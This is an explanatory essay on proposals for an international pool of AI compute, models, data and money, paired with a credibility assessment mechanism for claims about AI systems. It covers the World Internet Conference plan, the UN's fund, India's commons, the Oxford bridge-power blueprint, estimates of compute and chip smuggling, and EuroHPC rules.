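# A Global AI Resource Pool and Credibility Assessment Mechanism: Contents, Design and Use in International Security

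## What has been proposed and what problem it answers

A global AI resource pool and credibility assessment mechanism is a proposed international arrangement with two parts. First, states would pool AI resources (computing power, trained models, data, software tools, specialists and money) and draw on them under agreed rules. Second, a common procedure would assess how credible a claim about an AI system is, such as the claim that a model refuses to help design a pathogen or that an army does not use a system for targeting. No such scheme exists in full. Governments, research institutes and UN bodies have proposed or built pieces of each part, mostly with little thought for the other.

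Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI systems. The largest single concentration of it is Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its weights, so others can use its models without asking permission. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Grok 4 was one in 2025, but newer systems have since overtaken it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves. For example, government testing institutes from several countries jointly tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

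### Where the idea comes from

The idea has no single founding text. The closest source for its language of trust and credibility is Han Na's *China promotes coordination of AI governance*, an opinion article published in China Daily in July 2024. Han, who directs a research centre on cyberspace governance at the People's Public Security University of China, called for a "trust-based approach" to governing AI security but mentioned neither a resource pool nor a credibility assessment. The article's main contribution is to divide trust between states into three kinds. Rational trust rests on how each side understands its own interests and strategy, value trust on shared culture and ideas, and environmental trust on channels of communication and systems of governance.

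Han treats rational trust as a prerequisite for governing AI together, but ends by saying that it would grow gradually out of the standards and institutions that joint governance would produce. Han seems to regard this circularity as benign, with trust and joint governance reinforcing each other. But one side has to go first, and Han's sequence includes no step in which one state finds out whether another is telling the truth. A credibility assessment would supply that step, since it relies on evidence about a particular claim and does not require the parties to trust each other beforehand.

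Rough versions of both the resource pool and the assessment mechanism appeared four months later in the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024), which fifteen Chinese institutions, including Han's university, launched jointly. They urged countries to provide computing power and algorithms to others, especially developing countries, and backed an interoperable framework under the United Nations for assessing AI security risks. They left military AI to a separate international process, which removes the hardest cases from a scheme meant to serve international security. Meanwhile, China's government has moved from a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 to a 2025 proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *Cooperation makes AI public good for world* (2025).

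Western researchers had already proposed pooling AI resources, but from a different starting point. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute for "like-minded countries". Others modelled their proposals on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory that its member states fund together. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a "CERN for AI" in which many countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian development effort, possibly spread over several sites, to ensure that the technology is secure, safe and in the global interest. More recent plans narrow the membership again. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) is a plan for "bridge powers", states other than the United States and China with enough AI capacity to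 matter if they combine. In *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calls for the G7 to form a partnership among like-minded economies, beginning with a shared compute cluster for public-interest research.

The idea of a credibility assessment mechanism comes from nuclear arms control. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed a body for superintelligence like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea soon afterwards, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A more modest approach came out of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, whose proceedings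 are in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Participants looked for confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notifications or hotlines that lower the risk of states misjudging each other and do not depend on inspectors.

Proposals for pooling resources and proposals for inspection call for different members, which is probably the main reason nobody has properly combined them. Stanford HAI, the Oxford group and ECFR propose pooling among friendly states, which have the least need to check one another. Inspection on the IAEA model matters most between rivals, who are the least likely to share chips.

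One argument tries to combine the resource pool with credibility assessment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers a CERN for AI whose members include adversaries. Any member could hold back investment if it doubted the project's safety or security. If the incentives were good enough to start the process, commitments could ratchet up and the project could become a stabilising force in an arms race. On this view, the amount a state contributes shows how far it believes the others. This only works if members have some independent way of finding out what the project is doing. Otherwise they will hold back because of rumours, or fail to hold back when they should. The paper also warns that a single central organisation could hand a monopoly to an oppressive or illegitimate government, and doubts that existing proposals have a satisfactory answer.

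Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, gave a further reason for linking the resource pool to the assessment mechanism in *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, September 2026). He argued that middle powers that pooled their computing budgets, research institutions and expertise would gain standing to help verify everyone else. This limited point seems right, because a state that cannot run a serious evaluation itself can contribute little to a dispute about whether someone else's was fair.

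### The World Internet Conference plan

The fullest plan for both a resource pool and credibility assessment is the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and contributors came from Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent and from universities in Britain, Germany, Russia and Brazil. The text dates from November 2025 and appeared on a preprint server a year later. It proposes about two dozen mechanisms, five of which directly concern a resource pool or credibility.

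| Mechanism | What states would do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Common testing tools | Build open, interoperable testing platforms, benchmark datasets and libraries of risk-assessment tools for national regulators to share | Who maintains the tools, and how the test questions stay out of developers' training data |
| Mutual recognition | Accept one another's test results and certificates in high-risk applications, with the major economies going first | What standard an assessor must meet before its results count abroad |
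| Joint management of compute, data, algorithms and chips | Agree on transparent rules for these resources, to limit misuse and keep access fair | Who owns the resources, who may use them, and whether any hardware changes hands |
| Monitoring of frontier models | Assess the most capable models regularly, watch for misuse and report across borders | Who examines a model, and how much of it the company must show |
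| Emergency response | Suspend hazardous research, halt dangerous deployments, restrict flows of money and technology | Who declares the emergency, on what evidence, and what happens when a state refuses |

The right-hand column is long because the plan names mechanisms with little detail on how they would run. The conference suggests that the UN's new scientific panel on AI could support an early-warning system, and that a platform with a mandate from the General Assembly could coordinate the rest, with treaty obligations added gradually. These suggestions cover where to house the functions but leave open who would have the power to perform them.

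The precedents that the conference cites also do not fully support its proposals. It cites the World Trade Organization and the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping as precedents for joint management of compute and chips, but those bodies write rules and standards for goods and vehicles that belong to others, and none of them holds a common stock to distribute. For emergencies, it cites the expert committees that advise the World Health Organization during epidemics, which can recommend measures but cannot shut down a laboratory. The IAEA is a closer precedent because, as the conference notes, it both inspects states and helps them with civilian nuclear technology. No other existing arrangement comes as close to a bargain between a resource pool and a credibility assessment. The conference cautions that AI governance cannot simply copy institutions from other fields. One reason is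 that an inspector can weigh uranium, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy the file.

### Three things "credibility" can mean

The World Internet Conference plan uses the idea of credibility for three different things, and it is worth pulling them apart.

One problem is the credibility of the claims that a provider (the company or state body that built an AI system) makes about its system. For example, if a provider says its model will not give instructions for making a nerve agent, an assessor tries to get the model to give them. The shared testing tools and the monitoring of frontier models are for checking such claims.

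A second problem is whether states can be trusted to keep their promises. The conference proposes continuously assessing whether countries take part in AI governance and comply with what they have agreed, and tying the results to their international reputation, so that abandoning a commitment would damage it. The proposal relies on the hope that a bad report will embarrass a government into changing its conduct. That may work for states that want to attract partners and investors, but it seems much less likely to work for a major power that has already decided that the commitment threatens its security.

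The proposal also addresses the credibility of content, meaning whether a video or document is genuine or was produced by a generative model. The conference would align technical standards for watermarks and content authentication and set up a shared database for tracing AI-made material. The proposal cites China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, as a reference.

The credibility assessment mechanism in the two-part proposal deals chiefly with claims about AI systems. It could leave content authentication to that field's own techniques and standards bodies, but the promises of states are harder to leave out. An assessor tests the model that a provider submits. Those tests cannot show whether the same model is in service or whether the state is training another one elsewhere, so on these points the assessor has to rely on the state's honesty. Miailhe therefore lists verification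 against covert development and deployment and independent assessment of dangerous capabilities as two separate things to build.

The credibility of a government's statements about its AI also depends on what other governments know about that AI. Participants in the *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* workshop described how uncertainty about the behaviour of algorithms can keep states from signalling clearly to their adversaries, and so raise the chance of a war that neither side intended. Suppose that an autonomous patrol boat turns towards a foreign warship. If nobody outside the navy that owns it knows how reliably the system follows orders, other governments have little reason to believe an assurance that the turn was a malfunction, even if it is true.

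The broader term for this kind of activity is verification. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led sessions on it at a UN summit in 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, defines it broadly to cover both a party's assertions and its actions. Test results can help check assertions about a system, but checking actions, such as where a state has put its chips, requires other kinds of evidence.

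### Who holds the compute

The case for a pool starts from the uneven distribution of compute. Press accounts usually put the United States' share at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Miailhe presented these figures as current in September 2026, but the American and Chinese shares match those for March 2025 in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study that adds up the performance of known AI supercomputers. The European share appears as "under 5%" on a chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a publication of the bank MUFG. The chart credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve and labels all the shares as 2025–26 estimates.

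In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves 18% for the rest of the world, compared with about 10% in the older estimates. The difference may not reflect a change over time, because the older estimates count supercomputers and the newer one tracks chips across borders. Such shares are also sensitive to coverage. The supercomputer study puts China at about 40% at the start of 2022, with the caveat that this may come from thin data.

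By May 2026, the world's AI compute had reached the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, an AI chip that analysts use as a common unit, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By a crude calculation, the 18% hosted by countries other than the United States and China would be about 3.6 million of those units, which seems a reasonable basis for a pool.

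But a country does not necessarily control the computing power it hosts. According to the supercomputer study, many systems serve users elsewhere through the cloud, and some belong to owners based in another country. The study puts the share of private owners at about 85% in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's cumulative AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government that offers its country's data centres to a pool may therefore be offering computing power that belongs to a foreign company. Anyone setting up a realistic pool has to bargain with companies as well as states, but most of the proposals above are addressed to states.

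Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Africa has less than 1% of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and the price of AI chips there, relative to income per head, is 10 to 30 times the level in developed countries, according to figures cited by the World Internet Conference. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body recommended a global fund for AI with countries in this position in mind.

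### What outsiders can check

The other half of the problem is that all of these figures are outsiders' estimates. Economists at the US Federal Reserve, using the same Epoch AI data that the press relies on, treat the Chinese data as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. They also leave China out of their chart of planned expansion to 2030 because they lack information (Federal Reserve, 2026).

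Smuggling makes China's compute harder to count. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so nobody involved in the illicit trade has a reason to report it. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in the country. At the median, China's total would be about 2 million units, and the 1.3 million gap between the low and high estimates is about two-thirds of that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves smuggled chips out of its tally of chip owners.

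This uncertainty would affect a pool from the start. Many international organisations set members' contributions in proportion to national income. If a pool set them in proportion to national capacity, a member could understate its capacity and nobody could prove it.

Outsiders can check some claims by comparing trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. This is a small credibility assessment, in which an analyst compared two parties' records of the same transactions and found that at least one must be wrong or incomplete. The mismatch does not prove smuggling, since customs offices classify and time shipments differently, but it can help investigators decide where to look.

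Compute is easier to check than claims about what a model can do or will refuse to do, because data centres are large, draw a lot of power and depend on hardware that passes through customs. ITU reports that panellists at the 2025 summit thought transparency had declined as models grew more powerful, with thinner documentation of training data, limitations and benchmarks. By The Korea Times's count, nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model becomes powerful enough to need extra caution, but they have no common benchmark, and each company decides for itself when it has reached its threshold.

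## Deciding what goes into the pool

A designer has to decide what goes into the pool before writing its rules, because the contents determine which rules can work. The managers of a shared data centre can close a user's account in minutes, but nobody can retrieve a model file that a user has copied. So a state takes a different risk when it contributes computing power than when it contributes a trained model, even if the contributions cost the same.

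### Resources, access or proceeds

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divides benefit sharing into three forms. A state or company can share the resources used to make AI (compute, skilled people, data, knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, or the financial proceeds.

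Sharing resources gives recipients the most independence, since they can build models for their own languages and needs, but it carries the most risks. Malicious users could build harmful systems with the shared inputs, and leading states may refuse to share anything that gives them an advantage. Moving chips away from the leading developers could also slow progress that would have benefited the recipients. And the inputs depend on one another, since a country can do little with chips if it has no engineers, or with a description of a training method if it has no chips.

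The most awkward risk for a security scheme is that sharing might start a race. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in which a state far behind the leader has little reason to cut corners on safety because it has little chance of catching up. If the leader shares technology, the gap narrows and the race becomes worth entering. Sharing profits can have the opposite effect, because a state that expects part of the gains loses less by coming second. The effect therefore seems to depend on what goes into the pool. Between rivals, this is a reason to start with money, or with applications too narrow to help anyone build a stronger model.

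Sharing access saves recipients the cost of research. Access can mean a consumer application, a downloadable model or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's machines. Misuse is a risk, and poor internet access and high prices limit who can benefit. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet connection, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% of people were online in 2023. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average monthly income in countries the World Bank classes as low-income. Companies could charge less in poor countries, but customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price.

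Sharing proceeds is the most flexible form, since recipients can spend the money on anything. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. The proposal is attractive because companies give up little by making the promise while such profits look remote, but it may later conflict with their duties to shareholders. OpenAI began with a cap on investors' returns and by early 2025 was planning to drop it. Governments have a poor record too. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries met the UN's target for foreign aid.

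Some sharing may be redundant. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama 2 models hundreds of millions of times without any international scheme, and prices for API access have fallen quickly. A pool should probably concentrate on resources the market will not supply.

Dennis and colleagues also warn of coercion. A state that builds its public services on someone else's model can find that continued access depends on its vote or its trade policy. I think this is the hardest problem in choosing the contents, because the ability to withdraw a resource makes it both safe to share and useful for coercion. Contributors can use that ability to reward cooperation and punish cheating, but also to bully recipients. Making a resource impossible to withdraw would protect recipients from this but leave contributors with no leverage.

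### Properties of each resource

The table below gives a rough judgement of each candidate on four points. The first column covers whether one person's use of a resource leaves less for others, in which case economists call the resource "rival".

| Resource | Does one user leave less for others? | Can the contributor take it back? | How dual-use is it? | Who mostly holds it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
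| Compute | Yes, an hour of chip time goes to one job | Yes through the cloud, hardly at all once chips sit abroad | High, since the same chips train civilian and military models | American cloud companies, then Chinese ones |
| Model weights | No, copies cost almost nothing | No | High for the most capable models, low for narrow ones | Frontier developers, and everyone for openly released weights |
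| Paid access to models | Partly, since users share the provider's chips and somebody pays per request | Yes, at once | High, but the provider can filter and log requests | The same frontier developers |
| Ordinary data (text, speech, crops, health) | No | No, once copied | Mostly low, with exceptions such as data on pathogens | Web companies, publishers, governments, hospitals |
| Threat and incident data | No, although a leak to attackers reduces its value | No | High, since a record of a working attack can teach it | AI companies and security agencies |
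| Testing tools | No for software, yes for secret questions, which lose value with exposure | No | Mixed, since a test for weapons knowledge contains some | Developers, government testing institutes, universities |
| Experts | Yes | Yes, but what they taught stays behind | Depends on the skill | Companies in a few rich countries |
| Money | Yes | Only until the recipient spends it | Low directly, though it frees other funds | Governments, companies, foundations |

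A donor can provide **compute** by shipping chips or by paying for time on machines that stay where they are. Dennis and colleagues favour cloud access because the provider can grant, adjust or withdraw it. They also distinguish raw access to the hardware, which suits skilled teams, from ready-made platforms that handle the infrastructure, which would suit users such as a health ministry with two programmers. They expect leading states to resist buying chips outright for other countries, because those states guard chips closely and the United States restricts their export.

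Unlike cloud compute, model weights cannot be withdrawn once a contributor has shared them. Pooling weights that are already public would add little beyond a catalogue and some help with installation. Pooling private weights would require their owners to give up what they least want to share. Narrow models that companies keep private mainly out of commercial habit, such as those for crop disease or tuberculosis screening, may be a useful middle ground.

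Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that most of the data behind frontier models is already public, and that the expensive part is cleaning it and paying experts to label it. Companies have also had little reason to fill some gaps in the data. Leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English but more than 60% of the time in Yoruba, according to Gates Foundation figures in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026). Members can also contribute data without handing it over. In federated learning, each country's computers train on local data and send back only updates to the shared model. Abecassis and colleagues cite a project between the French agency GENCI and the University of Bristol as evidence that this can work across a border.

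Open data does not benefit everyone equally, though. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, worry that small nations will spend money and energy on a digital commons in good faith and end up as a training resource for the largest AI companies. Using a dataset does not deplete it, but whoever has the most chips gets the most from it. A pool that shared only data could therefore widen the gap it was meant to narrow.

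Threat and incident data means records of attacks on AI systems, attempts to misuse them and failures in service. This is probably the most directly valuable content for international security, but none of the designs below gives it a prominent place. The best analogy comes from Dennis and colleagues, who point out that the United States shares space surveillance data with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions. Both sides gain from the warnings despite their distrust because both lose from a collision. The analogy is imperfect because a warning about a satellite's path does not teach anyone to cause a crash, while a detailed account of how someone defeated a model's safeguards may teach others to do it. A pool could circulate the fact of a failure and the type of system affected, and share the method only with a much smaller group.

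Experts are scarce and mobile. Top researchers can earn more than $1 million a year at leading companies, and by one count for 2022, only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there. A pool that trains people without giving them anything to work on at home may therefore end up paying to train staff for companies abroad.

### The UN's network and fund

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a United Nations advisory body, has the broadest list of contents. It proposes a capacity development network linking UN-affiliated centres that would offer trainers, compute and training data to researchers and social entrepreneurs, along with fellowships and online courses. It also proposes a global fund to pay for shared compute, testing tools, datasets and a repository of models. The compute would be used to train models and to fine-tune existing ones, which means adapting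 them with a little further training.

On paper, this covers almost every row of the table. But the advisory body did not think anyone could realistically promise computing power that rich states and large companies have trouble getting for themselves, and it set the lower goal of putting "a floor under the AI divide". It also noted that none of the top 100 computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country, but cautioned that the list is only a proxy, since many such clusters lack the right chips.

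The Secretary-General's follow-up, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), estimates that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion would move a group of countries from the lowest of five levels of AI capacity to the next over two to four years. Countries at the lowest level have unreliable connections and electricity, and their governments have almost no AI expertise. At the next level, universities or public bodies host some basic compute and run early pilots. The UN expects most recipients to come from the 92 member states it classes as vulnerable. If all 92 took an equal share, each would get about $11 million to $33 million, enough for training courses and some cloud time but not for a proper data centre.

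The financing options are mostly borrowed from global health:

| Option | How it would work | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction contribution | Technology platforms donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of relevant transactions | An airline ticket charge has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006 |
| Development bonds | Donors pledge money over many years, investors advance it now, and the pledges repay them | Vaccine bonds nearly doubled the funds of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in their first five years |
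| Debt swaps | Creditors cancel debt if the debtor invests the equivalent in AI capacity | No sum given |
| Performance-based grants | Recipients get the next payment on reaching agreed targets | The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has disbursed over $65 billion since 2002 |
| In-kind matching | Companies supply compute credits or training at or below cost, and a broker matches them with countries | Donated equipment and training for clinics in Nepal |

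The transaction contribution would need a very large volume of transactions. To raise $3 billion, the platforms would have to apply a rate of 0.05% to $6 trillion of transactions, or 0.01% to $30 trillion. The airline charge offers limited encouragement, since it took about 19 years to raise $2.5 billion and the UN wants to spend up to $3 billion in four years at most. Air passengers also pay the charge with the fare, whereas a platform that had volunteered could stop contributing whenever its profits fell. Bonds fit the timetable better because they bring money forward, but they need governments willing to sign binding pledges of 10 to 20 years.

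The UN's financing report also notes that several recent AI funding announcements had no clear source of money. The UN has had trouble financing its own fund too. The Tribune's *AI future can't be dictated by a few countries or billionaires* (2026) reported that in February 2026, well over a year after the advisory body's recommendation, Guterres was still asking for the $3 billion. He described the sum as less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single large technology company, according to the Romanian outlet Mediafax's *Secretarul general al ONU solicită 3 miliarde*.

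### India's commons

Guterres made that appeal at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where the Indian hosts presented different contents, divided between two shared platforms. The Trusted AI Commons would collect technical tools, benchmarks and good practices, and the Global AI Impact Commons would collect successful uses of AI for other countries to copy, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). A separate Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI covered access to basic AI resources.

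All of this is easy to share, because one country's use of a benchmark or a case study leaves no less for others, and no major power would fight to keep any of it. This probably helped to attract signatures, which had reached 91 by March, including those of the United States, China and Russia. But the governments committed to very little. In the text that India's Ministry of External Affairs published, they "take note" of the charter as a voluntary and non-binding framework, and of the Impact Commons as a voluntary initiative. Fortune (2026) found the week stronger on investment than on binding commitments.

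There has been little follow-through so far. A month after the summit, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, described the initiatives as still at an early stage and noted that the declaration set up no mechanism for tracking them. The clearest later sign of follow-through is in a separate pilot run by the UN's telecommunications agency. India joined it in October 2026 as one of ten countries, bringing its domestic model of shared compute and open datasets, according to IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026). The pilot might matter more than the commons because it involves actual machines, but a workshop on what a testing environment would require is still far from a working pool.

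Two other designs fall between the UN's and India's. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) would link regional hubs, shared compute and multilingual datasets with a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits. It puts a common framework for evaluating frontier models in a separate annex, so resources and assessments are again kept apart. The Multilateral AI Research Institute, Stanford HAI's proposal for like-minded countries, would mainly pool researchers on joint projects. Its members would gain more from working in one place than from any hardware they could distribute.

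### The blueprint for bridge powers

The Oxford blueprint would pool fewer things (compute, talent and data) but has a much more ambitious goal, to build frontier models that belong to the members. The case for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people use it. The cost of running it grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. If ten countries split the cost of training a $1 billion model equally, each would pay $100 million instead of $1 billion.

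Abecassis and colleagues estimate how large that fixed cost will be. They start from $480 million for Grok 4 in 2025, which covers hardware and electricity but not staff, and multiply by 2.4 a year, the historical growth rate for the largest models. This gives about $1.15 billion for the leading training run of 2026, $2.8 billion for 2027 and $6.6 billion for 2028. The hardware for a leading cluster rises from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028. They acknowledge that the method is unreliable and cite higher forecasts, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of $5 billion to $10 billion for a single run by 2026. A developer also has to pay for failed runs and experiments.

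The blueprint compares these costs with Europe's public machines. The German supercomputer Jupiter has 24,000 chips, and five planned "gigafactories" were to have at least 100,000 each by 2027. The blueprint puts the existing stock in October 2025 at 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China. Like other outside counts, the G7 figure is closer to a minimum than a total. It is far below the earlier rough figure of 3.6 million for all countries except the United States and China, a group that also includes India, South Korea and the Gulf states. But the blueprint advises members to avoid foreign-owned compute, which excludes much of the 3.6 million. Nearly all the chips are American designs, so the plan also assumes that the United States will keep selling them.

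Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. I would not put much weight on this figure. They took the top 100 researchers under the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar and counted anyone who met either condition, so a Canadian who has spent twenty years at a company in Seattle counts the same as a professor in Montreal. Citations also favour people who published important work long ago over the engineers who run large training jobs today. Still, many leading researchers have ties elsewhere, which is a fair reason to try recruiting them. It is unclear how many would move, and the blueprint's plan to attract them with good salaries, substantial computing power and a mission is plausible but untested. The blueprint does make a good point that Meta appears to have struggled to reach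 the frontier, despite plenty of chips and data, because it lacked enough leading researchers.

Abecassis and colleagues concede that, for many commercial purposes, bridge powers may be able to simply pool existing open models. But they object that licences can restrict use (Llama's forbids most military applications) and that governments may stop companies from releasing models once these become dangerous enough. The blueprint is unclear about how far open models lag, giving more than six months in one place and, for certain capabilities, three months in another. If the lag stays short, the case for spending billions depends almost entirely on the fear that the releases will stop.

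### What 10,000 chips could do

It helps to put numbers on a modest pool. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and a year has 8,760 hours. Utilisation is the share of the time that the chips do useful work. So:

usable chip-hours a year = chips × 8,760 × utilisation

Running 10,000 chips at 70% utilisation for a year gives 10,000 × 8,760 × 0.7, or about 61 million chip-hours. To compare this with training costs, which are in dollars, the table assumes an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour for an H100-class chip. Dennis and colleagues give the costs of the two oldest models, and the blueprint gives the next three.

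| Use | Cost | Chip-hours at $2 | Share of the pool's yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | $78 million | 39 million | about 0.6 years |
| Training Gemini Ultra (Google, 2023) | $191 million | 96 million | about 1.6 years |
| Training Grok 4 (2025) | $480 million | 240 million | about 4 years |
| Leading run of 2026, projected | $1.15 billion | 575 million | about 9 years |
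| Leading run of 2026, Amodei's lower figure | $5 billion | 2.5 billion | about 41 years |
| Evaluation campaign, assuming 800 chips for 30 days | $1.2 million | 0.6 million | 3 to 4 days |

The prices are rough, and for the older models the conversion probably understates what the pool could do, because newer chips do more computation per dollar. But even if the prices are far off, a pool of this size cannot train a frontier model. The projected 2026 run would take nearly five years of the pool's output at $4 per chip-hour, and almost 19 years at $1.

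The pool could also train specialised models, fine-tune open ones for neglected languages and run those models for ministries that cannot afford commercial access. It could support assessments too. The last row is a guess, because testing bodies rarely publish how much compute a campaign uses, but even a campaign ten times larger would take only about five weeks of the pool's output. However, about a hundred campaigns of the assumed size would fill the year. If researchers and assessors are to share the same chips, the designers should reserve hours for the assessors at the start, because researchers with deadlines will use any hours left open.

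The same formula is a useful check on the blueprint. One gigafactory with 100,000 chips would supply about 613 million chip-hours a year, slightly more than the projected 2026 run needs. Five would supply about 3.1 billion, slightly less than the 3.3 billion needed for the projected 2028 run. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Europe plans seven, which would be enough if each were as large and did nothing else that year. The plan therefore looks feasible on paper for a year or two, and after that only with continued spending.

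### How a poor choice shows up

Idle hardware is the easiest failure to spot because managers can measure utilisation daily. If utilisation at the 10,000-chip pool fell from 70% to 20%, output would drop from 61 million chip-hours a year to about 18 million, and at $2 an hour the members would lose some $88 million of computing a year. The cause is more often unreliable power, uncleaned datasets or the loss of engineers to better-paid jobs than a lack of interest. The UN's financing report suggests a sensible order for the least equipped countries: start with a little local compute, rent the rest through the cloud, and build at home later. Managers can reassign unused cloud credits to another member the next month, while unused chips lose value in storage.

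It takes longer to notice that a model is outdated, because the files still work. At the blueprint's growth rate, a pool that paid for a leading training run in 2026 and kept the same budget could pay for about 42% of one in 2027 and 17% in 2028. The sign to watch for is members' own agencies buying commercial access while a free pooled model goes unused. Becoming outdated matters less for narrow tools, since a model that reads chest X-rays well is still useful after a better chatbot comes out.

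Staff shortages tend to become visible only when funding ends. According to the white paper that Khaleej Times describes, most grants last one to three years while institutions take a decade to build, and too few funders pay for the technicians who keep a system working after the pilot ends. The UN similarly complains about pilots that nobody has the means to expand. A designer could therefore track how many projects still run a year after their grant ends, and whether the same few well-staffed universities keep winning most of the chip-hours. If those universities do, any additional money should probably go to salaries.

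## Setting rules for access, security and withdrawal

Two working schemes already have rules on many of the matters that a global AI pool must settle. EuroHPC, a European body, buys supercomputers jointly with the states that host them and allocates time on the machines. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the raw material of most reactor fuel, in Kazakhstan for states whose normal suppliers have failed them. EuroHPC rations a scarce resource, but among friendly states. The fuel bank is open to almost any state that accepts inspection, but its uranium is usually easy to buy elsewhere. A global AI pool would have to ration a scarce resource among states that include rivals, so it could use some rules from each scheme but could not fully copy either.

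### What members contribute

The European Union's EuroHPC regulation ties each party's share of computing time to its share of the cost. The Union pays up to half the cost of buying and running a top machine, or up to 35% for a mid-range one, and controls the same fraction of its time. The host state or group of host states pays the rest and gets the remaining time, which a group can divide as it likes. The Union promised up to about €3.1 billion if the participating states at least matched it. If they pay late or too little, the European Commission can cut, suspend or end the Union's funding.

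Members have an incentive to overstate the value of contributions in kind. EuroHPC asks an independent auditor to certify the cost of these contributions, and can audit the valuation method if doubts remain. An AI pool would need stricter rules, because computing gets cheaper every year and a member could value old chips at the price it originally paid. Crediting members for the chip-hours they deliver, at the current market price, would be safer. A thousand chips running 70% of the time deliver about 6.1 million chip-hours a year, worth about $12 million at $2 an hour and $6 million if the price falls to $1.

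The European Union can pay for the share of EuroHPC that everybody uses in common, because it has its own budget and is not a host. A global pool has no equivalent funder, so its members would have to pay for that share from their contributions or from a fund like the one the UN has struggled to finance.

### Remote access and what it costs the user

A pool can give chips and weights to its members, or keep them in a few data centres and let members use them over a network. Remote access carries less risk because the operator can withdraw it later, and can also refuse a type of request or lower a quota without cutting anyone off.

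Once a member has copied the weights, the contributor also loses control of the model's safeguards. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that anyone with the weights can cheaply retrain a model on new data and strip out its safeguards, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. Licence terms are a poor substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Shipped chips are a lesser worry because nobody can copy them and they go out of date, but the contributor can no longer see how they are used.

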